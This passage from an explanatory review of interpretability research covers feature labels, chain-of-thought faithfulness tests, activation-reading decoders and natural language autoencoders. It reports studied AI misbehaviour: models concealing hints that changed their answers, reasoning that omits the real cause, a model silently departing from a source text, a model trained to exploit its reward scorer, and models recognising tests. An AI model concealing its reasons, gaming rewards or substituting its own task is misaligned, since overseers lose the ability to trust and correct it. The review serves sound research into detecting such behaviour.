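where both errors are root mean squares over the inputs. A dictionary that rebuilds the activations well therefore keeps most of the information needed for the output. If the decoder and $g$ are both linear apart from a constant, the contributions of the individual features, plus a baseline, also add up exactly to the output of $f_A$. When the team tested the bound on an image classifier, the actual error in the output was between a tenth and a quarter of the maximum.

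More than one explanation can meet such a guarantee, as the earlier toy example shows. Suppose the melanoma score is $0.5x_1 + x_2$, which is 2.7 for the activation $(2.2, 1.6)$. The "ruler" feature contributes $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, and the "ragged border" feature contributes $2 \times (0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.8) = 2.2$. These add up to 2.7, so the explanation is complete. But a dictionary with the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ would divide the same score into 1.1 and 1.6, which is also complete. Swapping the names "ruler" and "ragged border" would not change the sum either, but a dermatologist would then conclude that the classifier relied mainly on the ruler. Kůr and colleagues therefore state that the meaning of the concepts needs a separate evaluation.

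### Labels as hypotheses

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders can reasonably reply to much of this criticism that they never meant a label to be a finding. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt cite 2024 work from Anthropic that treats automatic labels only as hypotheses about what features represent and tests them by turning features up and down. A 2023 Anthropic paper had already said of its features that "we don't believe our features are completely monosemantic", meaning that some may stand for more than one thing. On this view, the method worked as it should in the coffin example, because someone tested a prediction based on the label on a new word and found that it was wrong.

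The reply holds for features that have been tested. But a catalogue of features presents the label "references to coffee" in the same form whether or not anyone has tested it on mentions of coffins, and the automatic scores are too unstable to tell the two cases apart. Thorough tests also take a lot of work. Klotz's team needed annotated photographs and hand-checked edits, and the three experts who used DECODE personally gave final verdicts on only 233 of the 16,384 features in one layer, or about 1.4%. Testing is most practical for the few features that a particular conclusion depends on, such as a "ragged border" feature that someone cites as the reason for a diagnosis.

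## Do explanations in ordinary sentences describe what the model does?

A feature label such as "references to coffee" covers one small part of a model's activations, but a paragraph of prose can cover far more, and anyone can read it. Such prose comes mainly from a language model explaining its own answer or from a second model describing the first model's activations. The text is usually fluent, whether or not it is accurate.

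### Why self-explanations sound right

A language model first learns to predict the next word in human writing, much of which gives reasons. If dermatologists usually write that they suspected melanoma because the border was ragged, a model trained on their writing will tend to give the same reason for its own diagnosis. It may do so even if something else in the prompt produced the diagnosis. Developers then train the model further on human ratings, which reward explanations that seem logical to the raters. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argue that this training favours plausibility over faithfulness. Neither stage compares the explanation with the computation that produced the answer.

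A self-explanation can still be faithful. When a model works through a long sum in writing, it may need the written steps to reach the answer. If it does, the steps are part of the computation. Researchers have to test whether this is true in each case.

### Planting a cause

Nobody has a correct explanation to compare a model's account with, so researchers usually plant a cause themselves:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
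2. Ask again with a cue that should not matter, such as a note hinting that the answer is C.
3. Keep the questions where the answer changed to C.
4. Count how often the model's account mentions the hint.

If 200 answers switch to the hinted option and 50 of the accounts mention the hint, the acknowledgement rate is 25%. Most of the other 150 accounts left out something that changed the answer. (A few answers might have changed anyway, since a model's output can vary from run to run.)

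Miles Turpin and colleagues used tests of this kind in 2023. In one, they reordered the options so that the right answer always came first, and models then tended to choose the first option on later questions where it was wrong. The models' explanations changed to support the new answers. Agarwal's team illustrate the problem with a question about whether "David Silva took a throw-in" is a plausible sentence. With "plausible" as option B, a model chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When the researchers swapped the options, it chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that midfielders do not usually take throw-ins. Many readers would find either explanation convincing on its own, but neither mentions the order of the options.

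A second group of tests changes the explanation instead of the input. Also in 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or added mistakes to them. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the part that they removed or altered. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) combines both ideas in a diagram. In a faithful chain, the prompt $P$ affects the answer $A$ only through the written reasoning $C$:

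$$P \rightarrow C \rightarrow A$$

If a hint in the prompt changes the model's answer while the chain of thought stays nearly the same, the hint has affected the answer without going through the chain. To explain how the model reached its answer, the chain must be necessary for the answer as well as lead logically to it, because the model may have computed the answer directly from the prompt and written a matching chain.

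### Results from 2025 and 2026

By 2025 developers were training models to reason at length before answering, but even these models often failed to acknowledge the hint in some earlier tests. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites acknowledgement rates as low as 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young then tested models with downloadable weights. A keyword search found the hint acknowledged in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only about 28.6% of their answers.

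Young interprets this gap as a sign that the models recognise the hint's influence but suppress it in the answer. That may be too strong, because answers are usually shorter than the reasoning and omit much of it, and a keyword can appear in a sentence that dismisses the hint. Still, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint. The rates depended more on a model's training and family than on its size. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) adds that faithfulness varies with where and how a cue about someone's preferences appears. A single percentage is therefore a poor measure of a model's faithfulness in general.

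Tests that alter the chain also give mixed results. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed steps from models' reasoning on four kinds of invented task, with 100 examples of each. Some were film reviews with conflicting cues, such as "terrible acting but beautiful story". On these, removing a step changed the answer 28–35% of the time for three models, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus series. For a fourth, MiniMax-M2.5, removing a step changed the answer at least 66% of the time on every kind of task. A low figure can mean that the model didn't use the chain to reach its answer, but it can also mean that the chain made the same point twice. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) finds that the difficulty of the task also affects how much the chain contributes to the answer.

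*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared models' chains of reasoning about the same question. When a model reached opposite answers, its two chains were 96% as similar to each other as chains that led to the same answer, and usually only the final attribution changed. Only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed along with its answer. If nearly the same reasoning can precede either answer, a reader can't learn from it why the model gave the one it did.

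Researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning without planted hints, which a critic could call artificial. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes earlier work by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, who found such cases by looking for contradictions. For example, a model might answer "yes" both to "Is X greater than Y?" and to "Is Y greater than X?", with a separate argument each time. The 2026 paper's own method found many more cases, including some where the chain of thought contained no false reason but left out an important part of the decision.

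A chain of thought can mislead even when it reveals the cause of the output. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) gave models tasks that required them to stay faithful to a source text. In 65.1% of its chains on one set of sources, a Claude Sonnet model argued for departing from the source, typically on the grounds that it was misinformation, and then did so. On safety and social topics the share was 96.7%. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without saying so, in chains that discussed only the document's structure, while DeepSeek-V3 mostly kept to the task. The Claude chains may well have been faithful, since they gave the apparent reason for the output. But a reader who had not seen the original instruction would find reasoning that looked responsible and no sign that the model had replaced one task with another.

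### Asking questions about activations

Researchers can read a model's activations instead of relying on its own explanation. In the simplest method, they insert an activation into a language model's prompt in place of a word and ask the model to describe it. This works poorly without further training, because the model's original training included no activations in place of words.

Question-answering decoders, such as LatentQA and Activation Oracles, are language models trained to answer questions about a model's activations. For example, researchers take a conversation in which a user asked for a paradox about quantum mechanics and record an activation from a later point. They pair the activation with a question, such as how the assistant engages the user, and an answer that mentions the paradox. The decoder learns from many such examples. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) extends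 the method so that one decoder can read several different models. This decoder receives the question and a translated form of the activation but not the text, so any correct detail must come from the activation or from a good guess. The paper calls the decoder's answer a "readout" of what someone can recover from the activation, and cautions against treating it as a causal explanation.

Guessing is a serious problem because the question suggests an answer. If someone asks whether a model represents its user as Russian, a decoder can say yes without finding anything in the activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained such decoders and found that simply rewording a question shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. When they asked one decoder about a model's answer to a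 query on bypassing electronic locks, it confidently produced an unrelated story about memorable brand names. The minimal training recipe probably made both problems worse. Decoders also need training questions with known answers, so researchers must already know something about what the activations contain.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work mostly at Anthropic, removed the need for questions and known answers. A natural language autoencoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that a passage of English takes the place of the list of feature values. It involves three copies of one language model:

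1. The target model, which stays unchanged, reads some text. The researchers record its activation $h$ at one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through.
2. The verbalizer receives $h$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description $z$, usually four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor reads only $z$ and produces a list of numbers, $AR(z)$, as its estimate of $h$.

Training adjusts the verbalizer and the reconstructor to minimise the average squared difference between the activation and the estimate:

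$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which it writes several descriptions and training makes the ones with smaller errors more likely. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained, which compares $L$ with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$:

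$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2\right]}$$

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6–0.8.

The loss does not require the description to be readable or true. In early experiments, the descriptions in some runs became garbled even as the FVE rose. The researchers therefore had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read snippets of text and write what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of each one, and they trained the verbalizer and reconstructor on these summaries first. A penalty then kept the verbalizer close to this style. The familiar terms in a description thus come partly from another language model's guess about what a model would be processing, and self-explanations are plausible because they come from the same kind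 of source.

### What the descriptions recovered

Despite this, the descriptions led to findings that other methods confirmed. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model started the second line, the description of its activation at the end of the first already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to make it about a mouse, then used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. When they added the difference to the model's activation, the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

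In another case, an early version of the same model sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. The descriptions kept referring to Russian long before the reply began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

The descriptions also suggested that models recognise tests more often than their output indicates. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's public summary of the work, reports signs of such recognition on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The researchers sampled 50 points from each transcript and counted the transcript if at least one description referred to a test, so the percentages don't measure the model's confidence.

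The autoencoder's descriptions helped an AI agent in an auditing game. The agent investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. This training led to odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. The agent won if it discovered the motive behind the habits. Without access to the training data, it won 12–15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them.

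### Invented details

The same descriptions contain many false statements, which researchers call confabulations. The description of the couplet included a quotation, "Wearing my white jacket", that was not in the prompt. The description of a passage on Korean history included a historical source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizers produced false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training even as the descriptions became more informative. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words.

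The flat rate was surprising. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, although the difference was noisy. One would therefore expect training to favour true claims and gradually remove false ones.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three openly available models and found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved. They used another language model to split each description into claims and check them against the input text. For the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, the text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims. The descriptions were still informative, since a judge that saw only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at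 least 96% of the time.

In one example, the text gave Jonn Hart as the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the text was about someone's real name, but it supplied three different names, all wrong. Two of the invented surnames, Gellell and Ellzell, resemble Grizzell, and a similar wrong name might help the reconstructor more than no name.

These percentages cover only claims about the input. An accurate description of an unspoken plan, such as the rhyme with "rabbit", could also count as unsupported because the plan is not in the text. The percentages therefore don't directly measure how often the descriptions are wrong about the model.

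### Identifying without describing

In October 2026, Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld argued in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the training score does not test whether a description is true. The reconstructor has to identify the activation the verbalizer was given, and a description can make that possible while being wrong about what the activation does.

A verbalizer's descriptions can all be false and still allow perfect reconstruction, because the reconstructor can learn to treat them as code words. Suppose a model has only two internal states. The activation $(1, 0)$ leads it to refuse a request, and $(0, 1)$ leads it to comply with a warning. The verbalizer swaps the descriptions, writing "about to warn" for $(1, 0)$ and "about to refuse" for $(0, 1)$. The reconstructor trains alongside it and learns to turn "about to refuse" back into $(0, 1)$ and "about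 to warn" back into $(1, 0)$. The error is 0 and the FVE is 1, the same score a verbalizer with correct descriptions would get.

Such a complete swap is unlikely because the head start gives both parts the ordinary meanings of words. Fraser-Taliente's team also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, but weaker evidence against a consistent error of meaning, since the French for "about to refuse" would probably lead the reconstructor to the same wrong state as the English.

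Šekrst and Geld worry most about a subtler case, in which a description mixes true and untested claims. In their hypothetical example, the first part of a description lists apologetic words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". The second part attributes a purpose to the state, saying that the model has chosen to break bad news gently. The list may be enough for the reconstructor, in which case deleting the second part would not change the score. Replacing that part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would lower the score only if the new wording moved the reconstruction away from the actual activation. This might also explain why training did not reduce confabulation, since a false claim close to the truth can help reconstruction. Consistent with this account, related false claims contributed more than unrelated ones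 in the deletion experiment.

They contrast this with an earlier experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found an internal feature for "Texas" that became active before the answer, "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A wrong account of the Texas feature would probably have failed this test, because the test checked a prediction about the model's behaviour, which a reconstruction score does not do.

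Evidence from a related method supports the distinction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev, who independently developed a similar autoencoder, could use its descriptions to pick the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the training cycle worked, "not that the descriptions are good". Simple linear probes classified the same activations better than the decoder did.

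Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did test some descriptions against behaviour. Besides the couplet, they studied a case in which a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions indicated a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and added the resulting difference to the activation, which made odd answers much more common. The effect was fragile, and they could not reproduce it through the public version of the model. Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits show a causal connection between the state and the choice. But the edit could have the same effect whether the state is a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain numbers.

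The same ambiguity affects the findings about test awareness. Making the prompts more realistic generally lowered the measured awareness or left it unchanged. This could happen if the measured state were a belief about being tested, or if it only tracked how artificial the prompts sounded.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already advise people to treat descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other means. Šekrst and Geld agree, but point out that this advice is hardest to follow where the tool would be most valuable. Researchers could look for the faulty Russian training data, but they have no independent record of what a deceptive model believes. The argument shows that a high reconstruction score gives little support to the part of a description that people most want to know about, though it doesn't show that any particular description is false.

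### Are the descriptions only copies of the input?

Another possible problem is that a verbalizer mainly rewrites the text the model has just read. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested this with twelve models, each trained to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. The study used Anthropic's released verbalizers, which had been trained on the original models and had never encountered the secrets.

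All the models received the same prompts, which contained none of the three secret words. A model's own word appeared in 12–25% of the descriptions, and another model's word in at most 2.8%, so the verbalizers were not only copying the input. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) had a verbalizer describe the difference between a secret-keeping model's activations and those of the original model, and recovered the secret word for most of the models.

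This is strong evidence that the descriptions draw on the activations. However, the researchers already knew which secret words to look for. An auditor who did not know them would have to pick out "moon" from descriptions that mostly mentioned other things. Naming the word also does not show how the model uses it, so the result is evidence against the charge of copying but does not resolve Šekrst and Geld's objection.

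### Changing what training rewards

Lek and colleagues tried to reduce confabulation by changing the reconstruction task. They point out that the usual score can ignore useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and always has length 1. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four possibilities. But the reconstructor has to give a single estimate $u$, also of length 1, and the lowest error it can expect is

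$$\min_{\lVert u \rVert = 1} \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - u \rVert_2^2 \mid z\right] = 2 - 2\lVert \mu(z) \rVert_2$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Right and left average to zero, as do all four directions together. The expected error is therefore 2 with or without the description, and the verbalizer gains nothing by writing "horizontal".

The alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a copy of the activation with random noise added, and the reconstructor has to remove the noise. Suppose the noisy copy is $(0.4, 0.4)$, which is as close to "up", $(0, 1)$, as to "right", $(1, 0)$. The word "horizontal" now rules out "up", so it improves the estimate and is rewarded. Repeating this at many noise levels makes the training depend on the whole distribution of activations that fit a description, rather than only their average.

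| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims: usual training | Flow-NLA | Correct classifications from the description: usual training | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA reduced unsupported claims by 8 to 17 percentage points, while its descriptions remained about as useful for classifying the text. Well over half the claims still lacked support. A false claim can still raise the new score if it helps to predict the activation. Lek and colleagues add that the comparison relied on automated judges, and that technical differences between the runs make it hard to attribute the whole improvement to the new score.

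In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) used a decoder that tries to reconstruct the original text from a single activation, without being given a question. A separate model then answers questions using only the reconstructed text, so a person can read that text to see where a wrong answer came from. To improve the decoder, they had it write eight versions of each text and scored them on how well they preserved the gist, the details, and the names and numbers. They then used preference training to make the better versions more likely relative to the worse ones.

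When a small Qwen model read activations from Llama 3.1 8B, preference training raised its average score for recovering gist and detail from 0.389 to 0.624. The best earlier method scored 0.492. Training on the better versions without contrasting them with worse ones barely helped.

The researchers also tested for invented details on 250 short clinical summaries, this time with Llama reading its own activations. Three question-answering decoders invented a patient's name in 87–99% of cases. The new method did so in 10%; it mostly left names out, and got only 3% of them right. Its rate of invented names was already 6% before preference training, so the improvement more likely came from asking the decoder to reconstruct the text instead of answering a question about the name. Preference training also made the new method worse at recovering a patient's sex, lowering its accuracy from 96% to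 70%, which is no better than the score without any information about the patient. For a doctor, a missing name is safer than an invented one, but a wrong sex could matter a great deal.

Both projects check descriptions against the input text, because researchers can find the right answers there. A verbalizer could get every detail of the input right and still be wrong about what the model does with it. *Would this change your answer?* tested this more directly by asking whether interpretability tools, including natural language autoencoders, make it easier to predict how a model's behaviour will change when its prompt changes. Predictions made with the tools were no better than those made from the prompt alone, and the result was the same when the test was repeated on Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on. The tools may still help to uncover a hidden motive, as in the auditing game, where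 the agent could follow up a suggestion with further questions.

Šekrst and Geld propose using the reconstructor to test individual claims in a description. An auditor would edit one clause and convert both versions of the description into activations. If the two activations are the same, the score doesn't support the clause, and the auditor should mark it as unverified. If they differ, the auditor can add the difference to the model's activations and check whether its behaviour changes as the clause implies. For the clause about softening bad news, weakening the state should make the model blunter. If the model stopped writing "sorry" but broke the news just as gently in other words, the clause would probably be wrong, even if the activation had been rebuilt accurately from the description.

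## What happens when a model uses concepts that people lack?

Explanations in words rely on a vocabulary people already have. If a model sorts the world into different categories, familiar words can only approximate those categories. A comment on the online post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the hypothetical example of a network unit that tracks entropy, roughly the amount of disorder in a physical system. Someone who has never heard of entropy might notice that the unit activates more when the system is warmer, then find that it also activates when two separate gases mix, and conclude that it tracks two unrelated things.

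The label "heat, and sometimes mixing" would fit everything this person has seen. But it would not lead them to expect the unit to activate when a gas expands into an empty container, which also raises entropy. Because they understand every word of the label, they can't tell from it that an idea is missing.

### Concept frustration

A missing concept can also make familiar concepts seem to contradict each other. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes every location by its distances to the North and South Poles. On the Earth's surface, moving closer to one pole means moving farther from the other, but a diver who descends gets closer to both. An accurate model of positions on Earth would need something like depth, which this person has no word for. If an explanation of the model's output included "closer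 to both poles", they would probably take it for an error, much as most people would dismiss "Chicago" as a clue to fake hotel reviews.

Parisini and colleagues propose a way to detect such gaps. They train a concept bottleneck model to find directions for the named concepts, and a sparse autoencoder to find directions that nobody has named. They then compare two named directions, $r$ and $l$, with an unnamed one, $j$. Let $Z_{rl}$ be the similarity between the two named directions, and $S_{rj}$ and $S_{lj}$ their similarities to the unnamed one, all on a scale from −1 to 1. The triplet is frustrated if

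$$\mathrm{sign}(Z_{rl}) \neq \mathrm{sign}(S_{rj}\,S_{lj})$$

Suppose the two distances have a similarity of −0.5 to each other, and similarities of −0.6 and −0.3 to depth. The product $(-0.6) \times (-0.3) = 0.18$ is positive, while −0.5 is negative, so the triplet is frustrated, with a strength of 0.18. The term "frustrated" comes from the physics of magnets. Similarly, if three people want to avoid one another but there are only two tables, at least two of them have to sit together.

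Three quantities can all be negatively correlated with one another, so frustration isn't a logical contradiction. The flatworlder mistakenly treats "closer to one pole means farther from the other" as a rule without exceptions. A frustrated triplet suggests that exceptions exist and points to a direction in the model that might account for them.

The result depends on how one measures similarity. The ordinary measure, the cosine, gives every number in the activations equal weight, although many of them may have nothing to do with the task. Parisini and colleagues therefore train another network to predict the answer and use it to weight the comparison:

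$$\mathrm{sim}_F(u, v) = \frac{u^\top F v}{\sqrt{u^\top F u}\,\sqrt{v^\top F v}}, \qquad F = \text{average of } p(1-p)\,g\,g^\top$$

Here $p$ is the network's probability for the answer "yes", and $g$ is the gradient of its score with respect to the activations. Two directions count as similar if moving along them changes the answer in the same way, particularly for inputs where $p$ is near 0.5, because the factor $p(1-p)$ is largest there.

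For example, the directions $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$ have a cosine of $0.36 - 0.64 = -0.28$, so they seem mildly opposed. If $F$ gives the first number ten times the weight of the second, the similarity becomes $(0.36 - 0.064)/(0.36 + 0.064) \approx 0.70$. It rises because the directions differ only in the second number, which now hardly affects the answer.

The researchers tested the measure on a simulated treasure hunt, in which models predicted whether a treasure lay within a certain distance. Depth shortens the distances to both poles on a round Earth but affects neither on a flat one. Over 50 simulations of each, frustration was higher on the round Earth under the task-weighted measure ($p = 0.0054$), but did not differ significantly under the version based on ordinary geometry ($p = 0.118$). The second result is weak evidence that ordinary geometry misses the effect, because a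 real but smaller difference could also give a $p$-value of 0.118.

### What a missing concept costs

Frustration can also make a model that relies on the named concepts less accurate. For a simplified setting in which all the relationships are linear, Parisini and colleagues derive the best accuracy that anyone could reach from the known concepts alone:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{\frac{T_1 + 2T_2 + T_3}{T_4 + \sigma^2}}$$

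$T_1$ is the useful information in the known concepts. $T_2$ is positive if the known and unknown concepts shift the answer in the same direction and negative if they shift it in opposite directions. $T_3$ is the part of the unknown concepts' information that the known ones reveal indirectly, $T_4$ is the part they cannot reveal, and $\sigma^2$ is random noise.

Suppose, with invented values, that $T_1 = 1$ and $T_4 + \sigma^2 = 1$. If the unknown concept is unrelated to the known ones, $T_2$ and $T_3$ are 0 and the best accuracy is 75%. If $T_3 = 0.2$ and $T_2 = 0.3$, the best accuracy rises to about 80%. If $T_3$ stays at 0.2 but $T_2$ is −0.3, it falls to about 71%. An unknown concept that opposes the known ones can therefore lower the best accuracy more than an unrelated one.

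In 600 artificial datasets, bottleneck models were less accurate when the hidden concept opposed the pattern among the known concepts than when it reinforced that pattern. They also predicted the known concepts less accurately. An ordinary network did not do significantly worse, so the task had apparently not become harder.

Two further experiments used real tasks. In the first, a model had to recognise sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. Positive and negative sentiment were inversely related, but sentiment strength rose with both. In the second, a model had to distinguish gulls from terns. White upper parts were positively related to a gull-like shape, while a solid wing pattern was positively related to white upper parts but negatively related to a gull-like shape. In both experiments, frustration between the first two concepts was lower once the model had also learned the third ($p = 0.0488$).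 This evidence is thin because both results fall just below the usual threshold of 0.05 and come from ten training runs that shared most of their data.

The researchers also knew which concept was missing in these tasks, because they had withheld it. Someone who lacked the concept would get only an unnamed direction in the model that clashes with two familiar ones. The flatworlder would still have to work out that the direction stands for depth.

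### The neuron for cats and cars

Sometimes people have the right concept but don't think to use it. For years, a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, was the standard example of an uninterpretable unit because it responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers explained such neurons by superposition, the idea that a network short of space packs unrelated concepts together. Nick Cammarata, who helped make the original case for superposition, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that these researchers misread the evidence.

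According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's report on the essay, Cammarata now believes that the neuron responds to a V shape common to cats and cars. A Chinese trade-press article by 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes how Cammarata's team reached this conclusion. Researchers often study a neuron by generating an image that activates it as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training data contained many cats and dogs, so the generated images tended to include whiskers and fur whether or not the neuron needed them to activate. The team constrained the generated images to activate the network more as real photographs do, and also looked at what suppressed the neuron. They found that fox faces, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat excited it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppressed it.

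Everyone knows what a V shape is, so people needed no new word to describe this neuron. The researchers had expected to label it with one object and found two, cats and cars, but a single shape would have covered both. However, almost any two things have something in common, so a determined observer could find a theme even for a neuron that responded to a mixture of unrelated things. The fireboat is useful evidence for the shape explanation because it is neither a cat nor a car. A stricter test would keep the object the same and change its shape, for example by comparing a car with a pointed front to one with a flat front.

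Cammarata's team also retrained the network with only 10 neurons in a layer that normally has 480. All ten were reportedly interpretable, but broader than before. One detected curves and rings, covering the angles that ten earlier neurons had each detected separately. This is evidence against the idea that networks respond to a lack of space by packing unrelated things into the same neuron.

Cammarata explains many of the remaining odd cases by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron also starts detecting things related to what it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the first and last would find nothing in common. Knowing the history makes the neuron understandable, though it would be hard to predict what it will detect next.

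### How much of a model is readable?

The essay also reports a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the audit counts each sign as a "neuron pole". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata cautions that the new figures depend on where one sets the threshold for "one thing", and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

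Researchers' reactions were mixed. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture much. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and said that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

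Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Someone might know what nearly every neuron responds to and still not know how millions of them together produce an answer.

In November, Goodfire published a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). AI agents ran experiments on neurons in another Qwen model and wrote a short description of each. Given a description, a judge model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This comparison is easy because random text rarely includes near misses, as the earlier example of the label "financial rates" showed. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activations with ones predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the damage they considered repairable. Tigges and colleagues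 found that most neurons have one dominant role but accept that some are "genuinely polysemantic", meaning they do several unrelated things.

The same study found that removing the weakest 92.2% of activations from the neurons studied made the model's predictions only 2.9% worse, as measured by its training loss. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit to 23 open models and found that larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each word or word fragment rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Nobody can read an explanation with 286,000 parts, even if each part is clear. This study measured how many neurons matter, but inneratom-ai has not yet tested the claim that 90% of them have one main function.

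A neuron that seems to respond to a mixture of concepts may also turn out to have a simple effect. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), by Shone and Dunlap, describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that activates both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, since the tool is called John the Ripper. An automatic description of when the neuron activates does not mention "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

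### New words for machine concepts

"V shape" and "John" are ordinary terms that the first observers had missed, but in other cases there may be none. In 2025 John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued that people cannot understand AI with their existing vocabulary and should add new words, or neologisms, to it. Some would give a model a precise name for something people want, and others would give people a name for something the model already distinguishes. A useful neologism has to be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to be informative.

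A language model represents each word or word fragment as a list of numbers, called its embedding. To create a neologism, the researchers add a new embedding to the vocabulary and collect responses that show the concept. They then adjust the embedding through training until prompts that contain the new word produce such responses. The rest of the model stays the same, so the word can only use distinctions that the model can already make. In their first demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of a model's responses and another made the responses more varied.

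In a later paper, Hewitt, Geirhos, Kim and Oyvind Tafjord trained new words for other concepts, including flattery and incorrect answers, and then asked the model what each word meant. To check each definition, they put it in a prompt in place of the new word and measured whether the output still showed the concept. This is a better test than asking whether a definition sounds right, because it can show that the definition is wrong.

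But a definition can pass this test without helping a person. The researchers found what they call machine-only synonyms, which are ordinary words that have an unexpected effect on a model. For example, asking for a "lack" answer made the model reply briefly. "Lack" works as a definition for the model, but few people would guess from it that the concept is brevity. A familiar word used this way can mislead readers more than a new word would, because they may assume they already know what it means.

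Both papers tested what models do with the new words, not whether people can learn them. People usually learn a word from examples and corrections, so they would probably need a series of examples to learn a neologism for an unfamiliar machine concept.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Lisa Schut and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, tried such a course with chess players in a study published in *PNAS* in 2025. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and became stronger than any person. It may therefore use ideas that human players have never developed.

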